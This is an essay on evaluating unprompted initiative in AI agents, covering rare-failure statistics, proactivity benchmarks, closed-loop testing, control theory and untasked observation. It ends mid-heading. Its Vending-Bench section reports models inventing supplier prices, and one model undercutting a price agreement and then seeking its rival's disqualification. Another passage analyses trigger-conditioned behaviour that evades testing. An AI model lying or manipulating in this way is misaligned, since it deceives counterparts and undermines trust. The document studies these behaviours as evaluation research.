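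Suppose an agent runs for 300 hours without doing anything unasked. The upper limit on its rate of unasked actions is then 3/300, or 0.01 per hour. Together, 10,000 such agents run for 240,000 hours a day, so the test result is consistent with anything from zero to 2,400 unasked actions a day. To lower the limit to one a day across all 10,000, the evaluator would need 720,000 hours without an unasked action, which is 1,000 agents running for a month.

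Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organization RAND that applies the same rule to miles instead of hours. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that such calculations assume neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

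Persistent agents often violate that assumption. Their memory grows, their owners give them new tools, and an update can replace the heartbeat prompt. The formula also treats 1,000 agents watched for an hour as equivalent to one agent watched for six weeks, which is correct only if the rate is constant. In an hour, none of the thousand agents will reach the state that one agent reaches in its sixth week, and the counter that acts after 208 days would pass both tests. An evaluator should therefore report the length of each run as well as the total hours.

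Test conditions may also differ from those of normal use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that behave differently when a trigger is present. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of random tests, an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests for a 1 − η chance of seeing it at least once. For a trigger that appears in one test out of 1,000, an evaluator again needs about 3,000 tests for 95% confidence.

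An evaluator who runs too few tests can badly misjudge how often a model fails. Suppose the trigger appears in one test out of 1,000 but in half of real use, and the model fails whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. By Srivastava's bound, for any method of estimating the failure rate in real use from 150 random tests, there is some model for which the estimate is off by at least ten percentage points on average. This is a worst case, but similar cases are easy to imagine. For example, test suites rarely include an owner who falls ill and stops answering, but this eventually happens to many owners.

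Replaying realistic traffic makes test conditions more like real use, but a test with too few conversations can still miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests models on the openings of past conversations and notes that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%.

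Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this problem. They study the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero, rather than counting failures. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and they use this trend to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested. An evaluator could try the same with heartbeats by saving the agent's state at many quiet moments and estimating how likely a message was at each. The evaluator has to choose a target behaviour in advance, so the method suits a known worry, such as an agent contacting strangers, better than actions nobody has thought of.

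## Benchmarks that score an agent's initiative

Proactivity benchmarks create occasions for an agent to act unasked, so that evaluators don't have to wait months for it to do so. Proactivity means acting usefully on a need that the user has not stated, for example by adding soap to a shopping list after a roommate texts that there is none left. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use that example in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* to introduce PARE-Bench, which has a typical design. The designers write a stream of events, in this case messages and the taps of a simulated phone user, and include needs that nobody states. At each turn the agent can propose something or wait. The simulated user, which is also a language model, accepts or rejects each proposal, and a program checks whether the task got done. The best of seven models succeeded in 42% of attempts at the 143 scenarios.

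Most benchmarks simplify one or more of these parts. A score can be evidence about an action's timing, content or goal, depending on what the benchmark leaves out.

### A hidden problem in a pile of documents

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a benchmark that gives the model everything at once instead of as a stream of events. The model receives about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to a fictional office worker, totalling about 108,000 tokens, and a list of about 25 possible actions. The files contain evidence of one problem, such as a missing document, and that evidence is often spread across several files. The model has to find the relevant files, identify the problem and pick the action that resolves it. For a missing document, the right action might be to remind the person responsible, but the list also includes plausible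 mistakes, such as complaining to management.

PROBE scores searching, identifying the problem and resolving it separately. The search score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant files that the model retrieved). For each of the other two steps, the model gets one point for a fully correct answer, half a point if only lesser details are wrong or missing, and nothing if it names the wrong problem or picks the wrong action. Over 1,000 cases, GPT-5 scored 0.65 for searching, 0.42 for identifying and 0.40 for resolving, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40. These were the best results in October 2025. The "40%" is an average that includes half points, so it doesn't mean that the models fully solved 40% of the cases. Scoring the steps separately was useful because GPT-4.1-mini identified the problem as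 well as GPT-5 did but scored only 0.20 for resolving it.

Much of PROBE's difficulty comes from reading through the files. Three people who worked from summaries of about 1,000 tokens, without the irrelevant files, averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for resolving it. Every case also contains a problem, so PROBE tests what a model does without being asked, but not whether it can decide if or when to act.

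### A hint in a conversation

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests for initiative in ordinary conversation. In one example, a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading the car the next day. One model wishes them a safe drive, while another suggests packing in reverse order so that the equipment they need first comes out first.

The benchmark has 198 dialogues of up to ten turns, with 624 trigger points at which a judge scores the model's reply. At 201 points early in a dialogue, the model has to infer a need from a single detail, and at another 232 it has to combine several. Harfi and colleagues call the remaining 191 "recovery" points. These come after the user has signalled that the task is finished, as in the car example.

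One language model, the Planner, selects which details the user will reveal and writes the marking scheme for each trigger before the tested model replies. A second model writes the user's messages in one of 24 communication styles. The model under test receives only the conversation, without being told that the test is about initiative. To compare 16 models on equal terms, Harfi and colleagues replayed the same dialogues and had each model reply only at the trigger points. The judge marks each reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail, and a vague offer of further help always fails.

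Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the early triggers but 17.0% of the recovery triggers. GPT-5.5 did best on recovery, with 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. Scores on the other two kinds of trigger correlated strongly with the models' results on six standard benchmarks, with averages of 0.80 and 0.86. The average correlation for recovery was 0.51, but its 95% interval is wide (0.29 to 0.71) because only 16 models were tested. Harfi and colleagues suggest that models differ on recovery in their policy as well as their ability. If so, recovery scores reflect propensity more than the other scores in the benchmark do.

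The extra advice seems to be welcome. When a model could see the recovery marking scheme, human raters preferred its replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. But the judge scores only the trigger points, so a model can add an unwanted tip to all its other replies without lowering its score. The user's messages also determine when the model speaks, since it was going to reply anyway.

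*π-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to 100 longer tasks for five simulated users. It credits the agent for meeting an unstated requirement, or asking about it, before the user has to state it.

### Several simulated days

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more control over timing. Its benchmark, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days, with a clock, working tools and a simulated user. In one scenario, the user, Jordan, asks on Monday evening whether a monitor really costs £150. The records show that Jordan will also need a £10 cable, and that nobody can check the stock before nine on Tuesday. A good agent answers the question, prepares a £160 purchase and schedules itself to return on Tuesday morning. The stock check happens only if the agent schedules that return, so the agent chooses the time, but the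 designers decided in advance which time would be right.

The benchmark scores three objectives. The first, task capability, means noticing a need and doing the work well, and is scored from 0 to 100.

Temporal allocation is deciding what to do now and what to leave for later. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone, which isn't enough for both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon, but the warranty can wait. The agent gets credit only if it takes up the purchase and explicitly postpones the warranty discussion.

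One measure of trust is how often the agent goes exactly as far as the user wants, whether that means preparing something quietly, suggesting it or carrying it out. The other is a rating from 1 to 5 by two judge models.

Oh and colleagues ran each of 23 combinations of model and harness 90 times, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw scored highest on the first two objectives, with 67.4 for task capability and 62.2% for temporal allocation (timing). The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, scored 62.7 and 41.1%, so changing only the harness lowered the timing score by 21 percentage points. The next-best model on timing, GPT 5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, scored 25.6%. No combination matched the user's preferred degree of intervention in more than 54.3% of tasks.

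The timing score partly measures whether the agent announces its decisions. On average, the agents correctly gave the urgent task immediate attention in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other task in only 11%. An agent that sensibly said nothing about the warranty until Sunday would score zero. The benchmark does include some cases where the opportunity has passed and the agent should do nothing. The agents were also often too cautious. When the user had fully delegated an action, they made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases.

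Thirty students and professionals also judged written scenarios, mostly adapted from the benchmark. They would accept correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases, but accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even when it needed correcting the next morning. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes then did too much or too little, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 when the agent returned to the right behaviour. The participants read about these agents rather than using them, so the exact figures may not hold in real use. The judge models' trust ratings mostly followed task capability, with a correlation of 0.70, and were much more lenient than the participants' ratings towards agents that overstepped. A benchmark that relies on such judges can therefore overrate an agent that does good work the user didn't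 want.

### Remembering to act later

Some behavior that looks like initiative is a delayed response to an earlier request. Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right time later without a reminder, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening. A person can recall the instruction when asked and still forget to take the medicine on time.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week, which resembles a board game. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee or making toast, and it can also carry out any pending tasks. The tasks appear under anonymous labels, mixed with lures that are never due. Of the 81 scored tasks, some are due at a set time and others after an event, and later messages cancel or reschedule a few. The agent sees the clock,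 the email and nine other sources of information only if it checks them.

The score combines correct actions (TP), wrong actions (FP) and missed ones (FN) over the whole week:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Liu and Gabriel tried eight models in eight setups. In the most successful setup, the agent could switch its own heartbeat on or off, and the models averaged 65.1%. (The paper's abstract gives this as GPT-5.4's score, but the detailed results list 79.1% for GPT-5.4.) With an automatic heartbeat that woke the agent every 30 simulated minutes, the average fell to 57.8%. Waking the agents more often mostly gave them more chances to act needlessly. Wrong actions rose from 178 to 489 across the eight models, while the agents caught only slightly more of the tasks that depended on hidden sources other than the clock (15.8%, up from 10.0%).

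Each combination ran only once, on the same simulated week, so small differences between models mean little. In a newer paper, *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a memory system that stores intentions separately and checks whether the time has come before acting on them. The model's F1 rose from 52.2% to 76.0%, and the share of tasks it carried out on time rose from 43% to 70%.

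In PM-Bench, the user supplies the goal and the condition for acting. A correct action shows that the agent recognised when the condition was met, often hours or days after anyone mentioned the task.

### Hits, false alarms and quiet periods

Suppose an agent with a half-hourly heartbeat wakes 48 times in a day. At three of these wake-ups the user has a real need, and the agent acts on two. The other 45 are quiet, but the agent acts on nine of them anyway. Three figures describe the day:

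Hit rate = 2/3 = 67%

False-alarm rate = 9/45 = 20%

Share of actions that were warranted = 2/(2 + 9) = 18%

Nine of the agent's eleven messages are unwarranted, even though its false-alarm rate is only 20%, because quiet wake-ups are so common. If the same agent took a test with 24 needs and 24 quiet moments, it would have about 16 hits and five false alarms, and 77% of its actions would be warranted. The agent would score higher without being any better, because the test contains fewer opportunities for false alarms.

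The table compares this agent with two very simple ones on the same day.

| Agent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Warranted actions | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 67% | 20% | 18% | 79% |
| Acts at every wake-up | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Never acts | 0% | 0% | None taken | 94% |

Without quiet wake-ups, a benchmark can measure only the hit rate, and the agent that interrupts 48 times a day wins with a perfect score. If the benchmark includes quiet wake-ups but reports only the share of correct decisions, the agent that never acts wins. An evaluator needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, along with the number of wake-ups of each kind.

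*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 28,528 events recorded during more than 500 hours of volunteers' computer use. The researchers assumed that people needed help when they turned to an AI model. To test whether an agent can tell when to offer help, they removed periods of inactivity and kept moments when people did not turn to a model but that closely resembled moments when they did. This makes the test harder to pass by noticing that nobody is at the keyboard, but it also removes most of an ordinary day.

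The published scores imply that about half of the remaining moments involved a real need. A program that always recommended helping would therefore have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. One version of Llama-3.1-8B did almost exactly this, scoring 50.4%, 99.0% and 66.8%. The best F1 for any model without extra training or long-term memory was 71.3%. GPT-4o-mini, asked directly, caught 96.2% of the needs with a precision of 52.7%, so it raised a false alarm at about 86% of the moments when no help was needed. The test doesn't include longer breaks such as lunch, when the model might raise fewer false alarms.

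PARE-Bench reports how often each agent makes a proposal, which makes the burden of interruptions easier to see. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash both succeeded about 42% of the time. But Sonnet made proposals on 12.8% of turns, and the simulated user accepted 78.2% of those proposals, while Gemini made proposals on 19.1% of turns, and the user accepted 67.1%. Nathani and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had reported only success rates.

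A model can also make more suggestions because it gives up less often. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that couldn't identify an object in a picture would ask the user for a better view. Some models asked more often than others because they were less likely to answer "I don't know", not because they understood the problem better.

The definition of a false alarm is worth checking because it can vary even within one paper. Bei and colleagues report a "false-alarm" figure for two benchmarks. On PM-Bench it works out as the number of unwarranted actions per step, and on the other it is the share of interventions that were unwarranted. In the 48-wake-up example, the same nine messages would give 19% by the first definition and 82% by the second, and neither matches the 20% above.

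Even a correctly defined rate takes enough data to estimate. If the occasions are independent, two hits out of three needs give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the true hit rate. The 45 quiet wake-ups give a much narrower interval for the false-alarm rate, roughly 10% to 35%. One day of testing can therefore show that an agent interrupts too much, but is too short to show that it reliably notices needs.

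### What a high score leaves open

An agent that scores well on a benchmark with many quiet periods can recognise unstated needs and choose when to speak, which is useful to know before installing it. The score is weaker evidence of where the initiative comes from, because the benchmark's designers supplied the occasions and the right answers, and usually an instruction to help.

If an agent notices something useful that the designers overlooked, it won't be in the answer key, so the benchmark counts it as a mistake. PROBE accepts only one action per case, and PM-Bench marks everything outside its list of due tasks as wrong. Reef's midnight greeting would be a false alarm on any of these tests. An evaluator interested in initiative should therefore read each false alarm, since the actions that nobody planned for will be among them.

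The effect of the instruction is easier to test. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without such an instruction. Each simulated user has standing preferences that they never volunteer, such as avoiding crowded events. While handling everyday tasks, the agent can ask about preferences that it doesn't need yet. Later the user goes offline, an invitation to a crowded event arrives, and the agent has to answer it alone.

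Without any instruction to ask, eight models did badly at these later decisions. Giving them the relevant preference raised their accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, so they could use the information once they had it. General encouragement to ask about lasting preferences closed at most 15.5% of that gap. Wu and colleagues designed the comparison to find out why agents fail, but it would also help show where an agent's goal came from. If an agent asks only when the prompt encourages it to, the prompt is the likely source of the goal. If it asks without encouragement, the goal may still come from its training as a helpful assistant, which is one reason to observe agents with no instruction to help.

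ProactBench avoids telling the model to show initiative, but its fixed dialogues are another limitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the assistant's side of the earlier conversation, so each new model continues from replies it might not have given. If a model would have dealt with a problem at the third turn, the user still raises it at the fifth. Harfi and colleagues rebuilt 20 of the dialogues with GPT-5.5 in Gemini's place and found a broadly similar ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show what any model would have done in a conversation that its own earlier advice had changed.

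## Closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions change what it sees next

ProactBench's fixed dialogues are an open-loop test, in which the evaluator sets all the inputs in advance. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it sees next. If it cancels a meeting, the meeting disappears from the calendar and somebody may write to complain. Some proactivity benchmarks partly close the loop with simulated users who can accept or reject a proposal. Research on self-driving cars offers some evidence of how much the difference matters, because many driving systems have been tested both ways.

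### Open and closed loops in driving

An open-loop driving test uses recordings of a human driver. The software receives the camera images from one moment and plans a path for the next few seconds, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the one the human took. The test then moves to another recorded moment, where the car is on the human's path regardless of what the software planned. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car follows the planned path, and the next images show the view from where it ended up.

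Suppose the software steers one degree too far to the left. At 10 metres per second, the car will be 0.7 metres off course after four seconds, probably still in its lane. An open-loop test starts every plan from the human's path, so it records the same 0.7 metres each time and can't show whether the software would correct the drift. In a closed loop the drift continues, and after 20 seconds the car is 3.5 metres off course and in the next lane, unless the software steers back. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that software trained to imitate good drivers has few examples of a car in the wrong place to learn from, so after one mistake it is more likely to make another.

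In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving systems that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. Each route's score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The driving score is the average over all routes.

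Across seven systems, the plain distance from the human's path did not predict the driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of -0.36 (p = 0.43). A perfect measure would give -1, because smaller errors should go with higher scores. The seven pairs of results they list give -0.14 instead, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

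A different open-loop score did much better. The benchmark NAVSIM also judges a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, but it scores the likely consequences of the plan instead of its distance from the human's path:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a crash can reduce the whole score to zero. For eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

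The two rankings still disagreed in places. SafeDrive came third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, even though it had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly makes almost no difference over four seconds, but over a whole route the car can miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. Recorded traffic also hides the effects of timidity, since a car that never takes a gap can get stuck when other drivers react to it. It hides the effects of aggression too, because a recorded car doesn't brake or swerve when the tested car cuts in front of it.

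All of this is plausible, but it explains SafeDrive's result less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that overtook it on Bench2Drive. Under the scoring rules Wang and colleagues used for these eight systems, slow driving counts towards a separate efficiency measure rather than the driving score.

The samples are also very small. A rough 95% interval for the eight-system correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. For the seven-system correlation, recalculated as -0.14, it runs from about -0.8 to 0.7, so plain distance could be a fairly good predictor or a useless one. The two correlations come from different sets of systems under different scoring rules, and the same system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. The comparison gives good reason to doubt plain distance, but it doesn't establish how much better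 the NAVSIM score is.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested a larger sample, 82 variants of one driving model, on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Codevilla and colleagues had found two open-loop measures promising on simpler roads in 2018, but on these harder routes the measures' correlations with the driving score were only 0.22 and 0.56. Aich and colleagues proposed a new measure that gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain, and its correlation was 0.69. NAVSIM's 0.90 may not carry over to other settings, since its score did worse than the new measure here. But the 82 variants are far from independent, because many are the same network at a different stage of training or with a different share of its connections switched off at random.

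These studies are about cars, but language-model agents can compound their errors too. An agent that misreads a date on Monday and saves the wrong date to memory may plan the rest of the week around it. A test that restores the correct memory before every question will record the first mistake but miss the planning errors that would have followed from it.

### What a response curve describes

A record of inputs and outputs is also harder to interpret in a closed loop. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, applied engineering control theory to psychology and argued that researchers were misreading their experiments. They changed a stimulus, plotted the response, and took the curve as a fact about the person or animal. Powers showed that if a system's response affects what it senses, the curve can mostly reflect the environment.

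A thermostat shows why. Let i be the room temperature that the thermostat senses, r the target temperature, o the heating, and d the temperature the room would have without any heating. A simple version of Powers's equations is:

o = G(r − i)

i = k·o + d

G is how strongly the thermostat reacts to a gap between the target and the actual temperature. k is how much each unit of heating warms the room, which depends on things like the walls and windows. Putting the second equation into the first and solving gives:

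o = G(r − d) / (1 + kG)

i = (kG·r + d) / (1 + kG)

If d rises by one degree, the heating therefore changes by −G/(1 + kG). With k = 1, this is −0.990 when G = 100 and −0.999 when G = 1000, so making the thermostat ten times as reactive changes the response by less than 1%. With k = 2 and G = 100, the response is −0.498, so doubling the effect of heating on the room roughly halves it. As G grows, the response approaches −1/k, which depends only on the room. Somebody who cooled the room in steps and plotted the heating would get a straight line whose slope measures the room rather than the thermostat.

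This holds only when the feedback is strong. With k = 1, the response is -0.50 at G = 1 and -0.67 at G = 2, so we can learn something about a weak controller from the curve.

Powers tested the idea on people, who used a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down at random. They could see the bar but not the disturbance pushing it. The correlation between the disturbance and the stick was above 0.99 in size, while the correlation between the bar's position and the stick was usually below 0.1. A researcher looking for the stimulus behind the stick movements would have dismissed the bar, although everything the person knew about the disturbance came from it. Powers then changed how the stick moved the bar. People's response curves changed to match, and in the milder version of this experiment most of them didn't notice any difference. He describes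 typical results from practised participants and doesn't give figures for a whole group, but he chose demonstrations that other people could easily repeat.

The effects of changing the target are the useful part for a test of initiative. The table starts with a target of 20 degrees in a room that would be 10 degrees without heating, with k = 1 and G = 100.

| Situation | Target (r) | Unheated room (d) | Heating (o) | Room temperature (i) |
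|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 9.90 | 19.90 |
| The night gets colder | 20 | 9 | 10.89 | 19.89 |
| The target goes up | 21 | 10 | 10.89 | 20.89 |

The heating rises by 0.990 whether the target goes up by one degree or the temperature the room would have without heating drops by one degree, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart by watching the heater. The observer can tell them apart by the actual room temperature, which rises by 0.990 degrees in the first case and falls by only 0.0099 degrees in the second.

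Suppose an agent keeps its owner's inbox at about 20 unread emails. On Monday 50 emails arrive and it files 50. On Tuesday it files 60. If 60 arrived, the inbox is still at 20, and the agent is doing what it did before with more email to file. If only 50 arrived, the inbox is down to 10, and something about the agent's target has changed. Its action log contains 60 filed emails either way. An evaluator who counts unprompted actions, as many proactivity scores do, could therefore mistake a response to more email for an increase in initiative.

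### Finding out what an agent is controlling

Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* retells an older way of recognizing a goal, from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but the filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet. If a wall is in Romeo's way, he changes his path to get over it and keeps trying to reach Juliet.

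Powers turned this into a procedure, the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable a system keeps steady, disturbs it, and calculates how much the variable would change if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If it changes much less than that, the system is probably controlling it. As a final check, the experimenter stops the system from sensing the variable, and the system should then fail to keep it steady.

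In Powers's version, four bars moved on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved two of them in one direction and two in the other. Each person picked one bar to hold steady. Because the stick affected every bar, its movements didn't directly show which one the person had picked, but only the chosen bar varied much less than expected. When a strip of cardboard covered the chosen bar, the person could no longer hold it steady. Covering the others made no difference.

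Powers then asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. Some kept two of the bars level with each other while both drifted up and down. The same stick and screen allowed at least 16 such choices. An experimenter who checked each of the four bars separately and never thought of the gap between two of them would have found no control. The experimenter therefore has to guess what an agent wants before the test can confirm it.

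An evaluator could run the same test on the email agent by adding 30 unread messages one day and marking 15 as read another day. If the unread count returns to 20 both times, the agent is probably holding it there. If it returns only after the additions, 20 is only a maximum. The evaluator could then disable the tool for filing emails to see whether the agent finds another way to clear them, and lastly hide the inbox to check that the corrections stop. If the agent runs on a half-hourly heartbeat, each step has to last several wake-ups, since it can't correct anything while idle.

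The test suits behaviour that continues for a while. It would be little use for a single event like Reef's midnight greeting, because there is no obvious variable to disturb. Powers also warned against assuming that all behaviour is control. Reef's research job kept retrying a write that couldn't succeed, which is more like the filings than Romeo.

Even when the test clearly identifies the target a person is maintaining, it can't show whether the person chose it. In Powers's first experiment, he asked people to hold the bar level with the middle of the screen. In his second, he asked them to hold it at another position of their choice. They controlled the bar just as well, and the records looked the same apart from the bar's position.

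Powers and Marken would put the target inside the person in both experiments, since an instruction has no effect until the person accepts it. Engineers usually draw a machine's target as an input, because someone else sets it. Marken argues that this choice shapes the research, because people who place the target outside the system study how well the system follows it, while people who place it inside try to find out what the system is controlling. Neither picture quite fits an agent whose target is a sentence in a text file that both the owner and the agent can edit.

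### A simulated year in business

Language-model agents now take closed-loop tests that cover months of simulated time. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays a location fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if the model can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The model has to find suppliers online, negotiate by email, move stock from storage to the machine, and set prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

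Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each of the three models in September. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The best model at that point, GPT-6 Astra, had averaged $15,515, and the older Grok 4.3 had finished with $35, having lost nearly all its starting money. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, which helps explain why there are so few runs. Small differences between models may therefore be luck. Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, so it isn't clear that Opus 5.5 is worse than its predecessor.

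The test can show whether a model persists and recovers from setbacks, which a single question can't. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by continuing to negotiate or finding better suppliers. When a supplier closes, the model has to notice stock is running out and find another supplier, or its income will fall.

The test also shows what models do when their actions have consequences. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front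 of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Nobody told the model to lie, or when, so the timing and content of the lies came from the model, in response to emails from suppliers. The lies served a goal set in the system prompt, which makes profit the "primary goal" and the final bank balance the only thing that counts. They are evidence of what Opus 5.5 will do to reach a goal it has been given.

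When several agents share a market, it is harder to tell which one started something. Inc. Russia describes a competitive version of the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 sold no water that night and matched that price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified. A log of Opus alone would show that it broke the agreement, but not that Sol had broken it first. Opus did break other agreements as well.

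Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and planned for a second machine, although the test had given it only one to run. This looks more like a new goal than the lies do, but it could equally be a way of making money, which the prompt had asked for. To try to tell which it is, an evaluator could replace the profit goal with an instruction to keep the machine stocked and see whether the wholesale business still appears. The models also identified the test as a simulation, so they may have treated it as a game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. Nobody has shown that current models can tell a game from real life, as people usually can.

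Comparisons of this kind need many runs. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that every run of Vending-Bench 2 is different because the suppliers are also language models. If an evaluator deletes a sentence from the prompt and the agent stops lying, the deletion may be the reason, or a supplier may have offered a better price. Some newer benchmarks are easier to repeat. YC-Bench simulates a year at a startup whose clients follow fixed rules, and RetailBench simulates 180 days at a supermarket using real data. But YC-Bench leaves out negotiation with suppliers, and RetailBench leaves out the exchanges with other language models that led to the lies.

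All of these benchmarks give the agent a goal. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests that score agents mainly on the money they make running online shops, supermarkets and vending machines. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives models more freedom by letting them think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. Fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales between them and lost a total of $2,742. But Andon Labs had still asked the models to compete for the most profit. An evaluator has to remove that instruction to find out whether a model would start a business on its own initiative.

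## Observing an agent that has been given no task

The simplest way to remove an agent's instructions is to give it no task. The evaluator keeps the agent's surroundings constant and records what it does. As in a run of silent ticks, any change in behaviour must then come from inside the system or from chance. Biologists have used the same method on animals, and a study of fruit flies shows how much work it takes to rule out chance.

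### Fruit flies in a blank arena

For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued each fruit fly to a copper hook and attached the hook to a meter that measured how hard the fly was trying to turn. The fly beat its wings but stayed in place in the middle of a lit drum. Fruit flies change direction in sudden jerks, which the meter registered as spikes. The researchers analysed the intervals between spikes over 30 minutes of flight.

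The experiment used three groups of 13 flies. One group flew in a plain white drum that never moved, so trying to turn didn't change what the flies saw. For the other two groups, a motor rotated the drum in the opposite direction to each attempted turn, so the view changed as if the fly were really turning. One of these drums had a single black stripe to steer by, and the other had an even pattern of dashes. The flies in the plain drum kept making turns even though there was nothing to turn towards or avoid.

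Three models of noise, meaning random fluctuations in the fly's nerves or in the laboratory, did not fully reproduce the timing of the flies' spikes. In the simplest model, a fly produces spikes at a constant average rate, and each spike is independent of the others. The flies had more very long intervals than this would produce. In the second model, the rate drifts up and down at random, which produces a similar mix of short and long intervals. Maye and colleagues shuffled the order of the intervals and recalculated a measure of the sequence's structure. Shuffling made a significant difference for the flies but not for the simulated noise, so the length of a fly's interval depended partly on earlier ones. They also simulated a chain of random processes, each setting the pace of the next. Intervals in this model depend somewhat on earlier ones, but the flies' intervals had stronger long-range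 correlations.

Finally, they used part of each record to predict the rest. Their predictions improved when they allowed for nonlinear effects, in which a small change can produce a disproportionately large result. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a mechanism that follows largely deterministic rules but is so sensitive to small differences that nobody can predict its output exactly.

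The case against these particular kinds of noise is strong, but what initiates the behavior is less clear. The researchers built a simulated fly from three linked nonlinear generators. They could tune it to match a real fly's turning or its nonlinear signature, but not both at once. They also treat noise as a sign of external causes and nonlinearity as a sign of internal ones, although noise in a fly's own nerves is internal too.

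A later analysis supports the original one. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, treated the flies' turns as strings of lefts and rights. They call a string random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. An endless row of lefts is far from random but not very interesting, so they also estimated logical depth, which is roughly how long a short program has to run to produce the string. Random strings and trivially repetitive ones both have little depth. Of the three groups, the flies in the plain drum had the least random turns and the greatest depth. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so the figures are estimates from running a huge number of tiny programs. The analysis lists 6, 18 and 13 flies in its groups instead of the original 13 in each, so it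 may not cover exactly the same flights.

### Actions and responses

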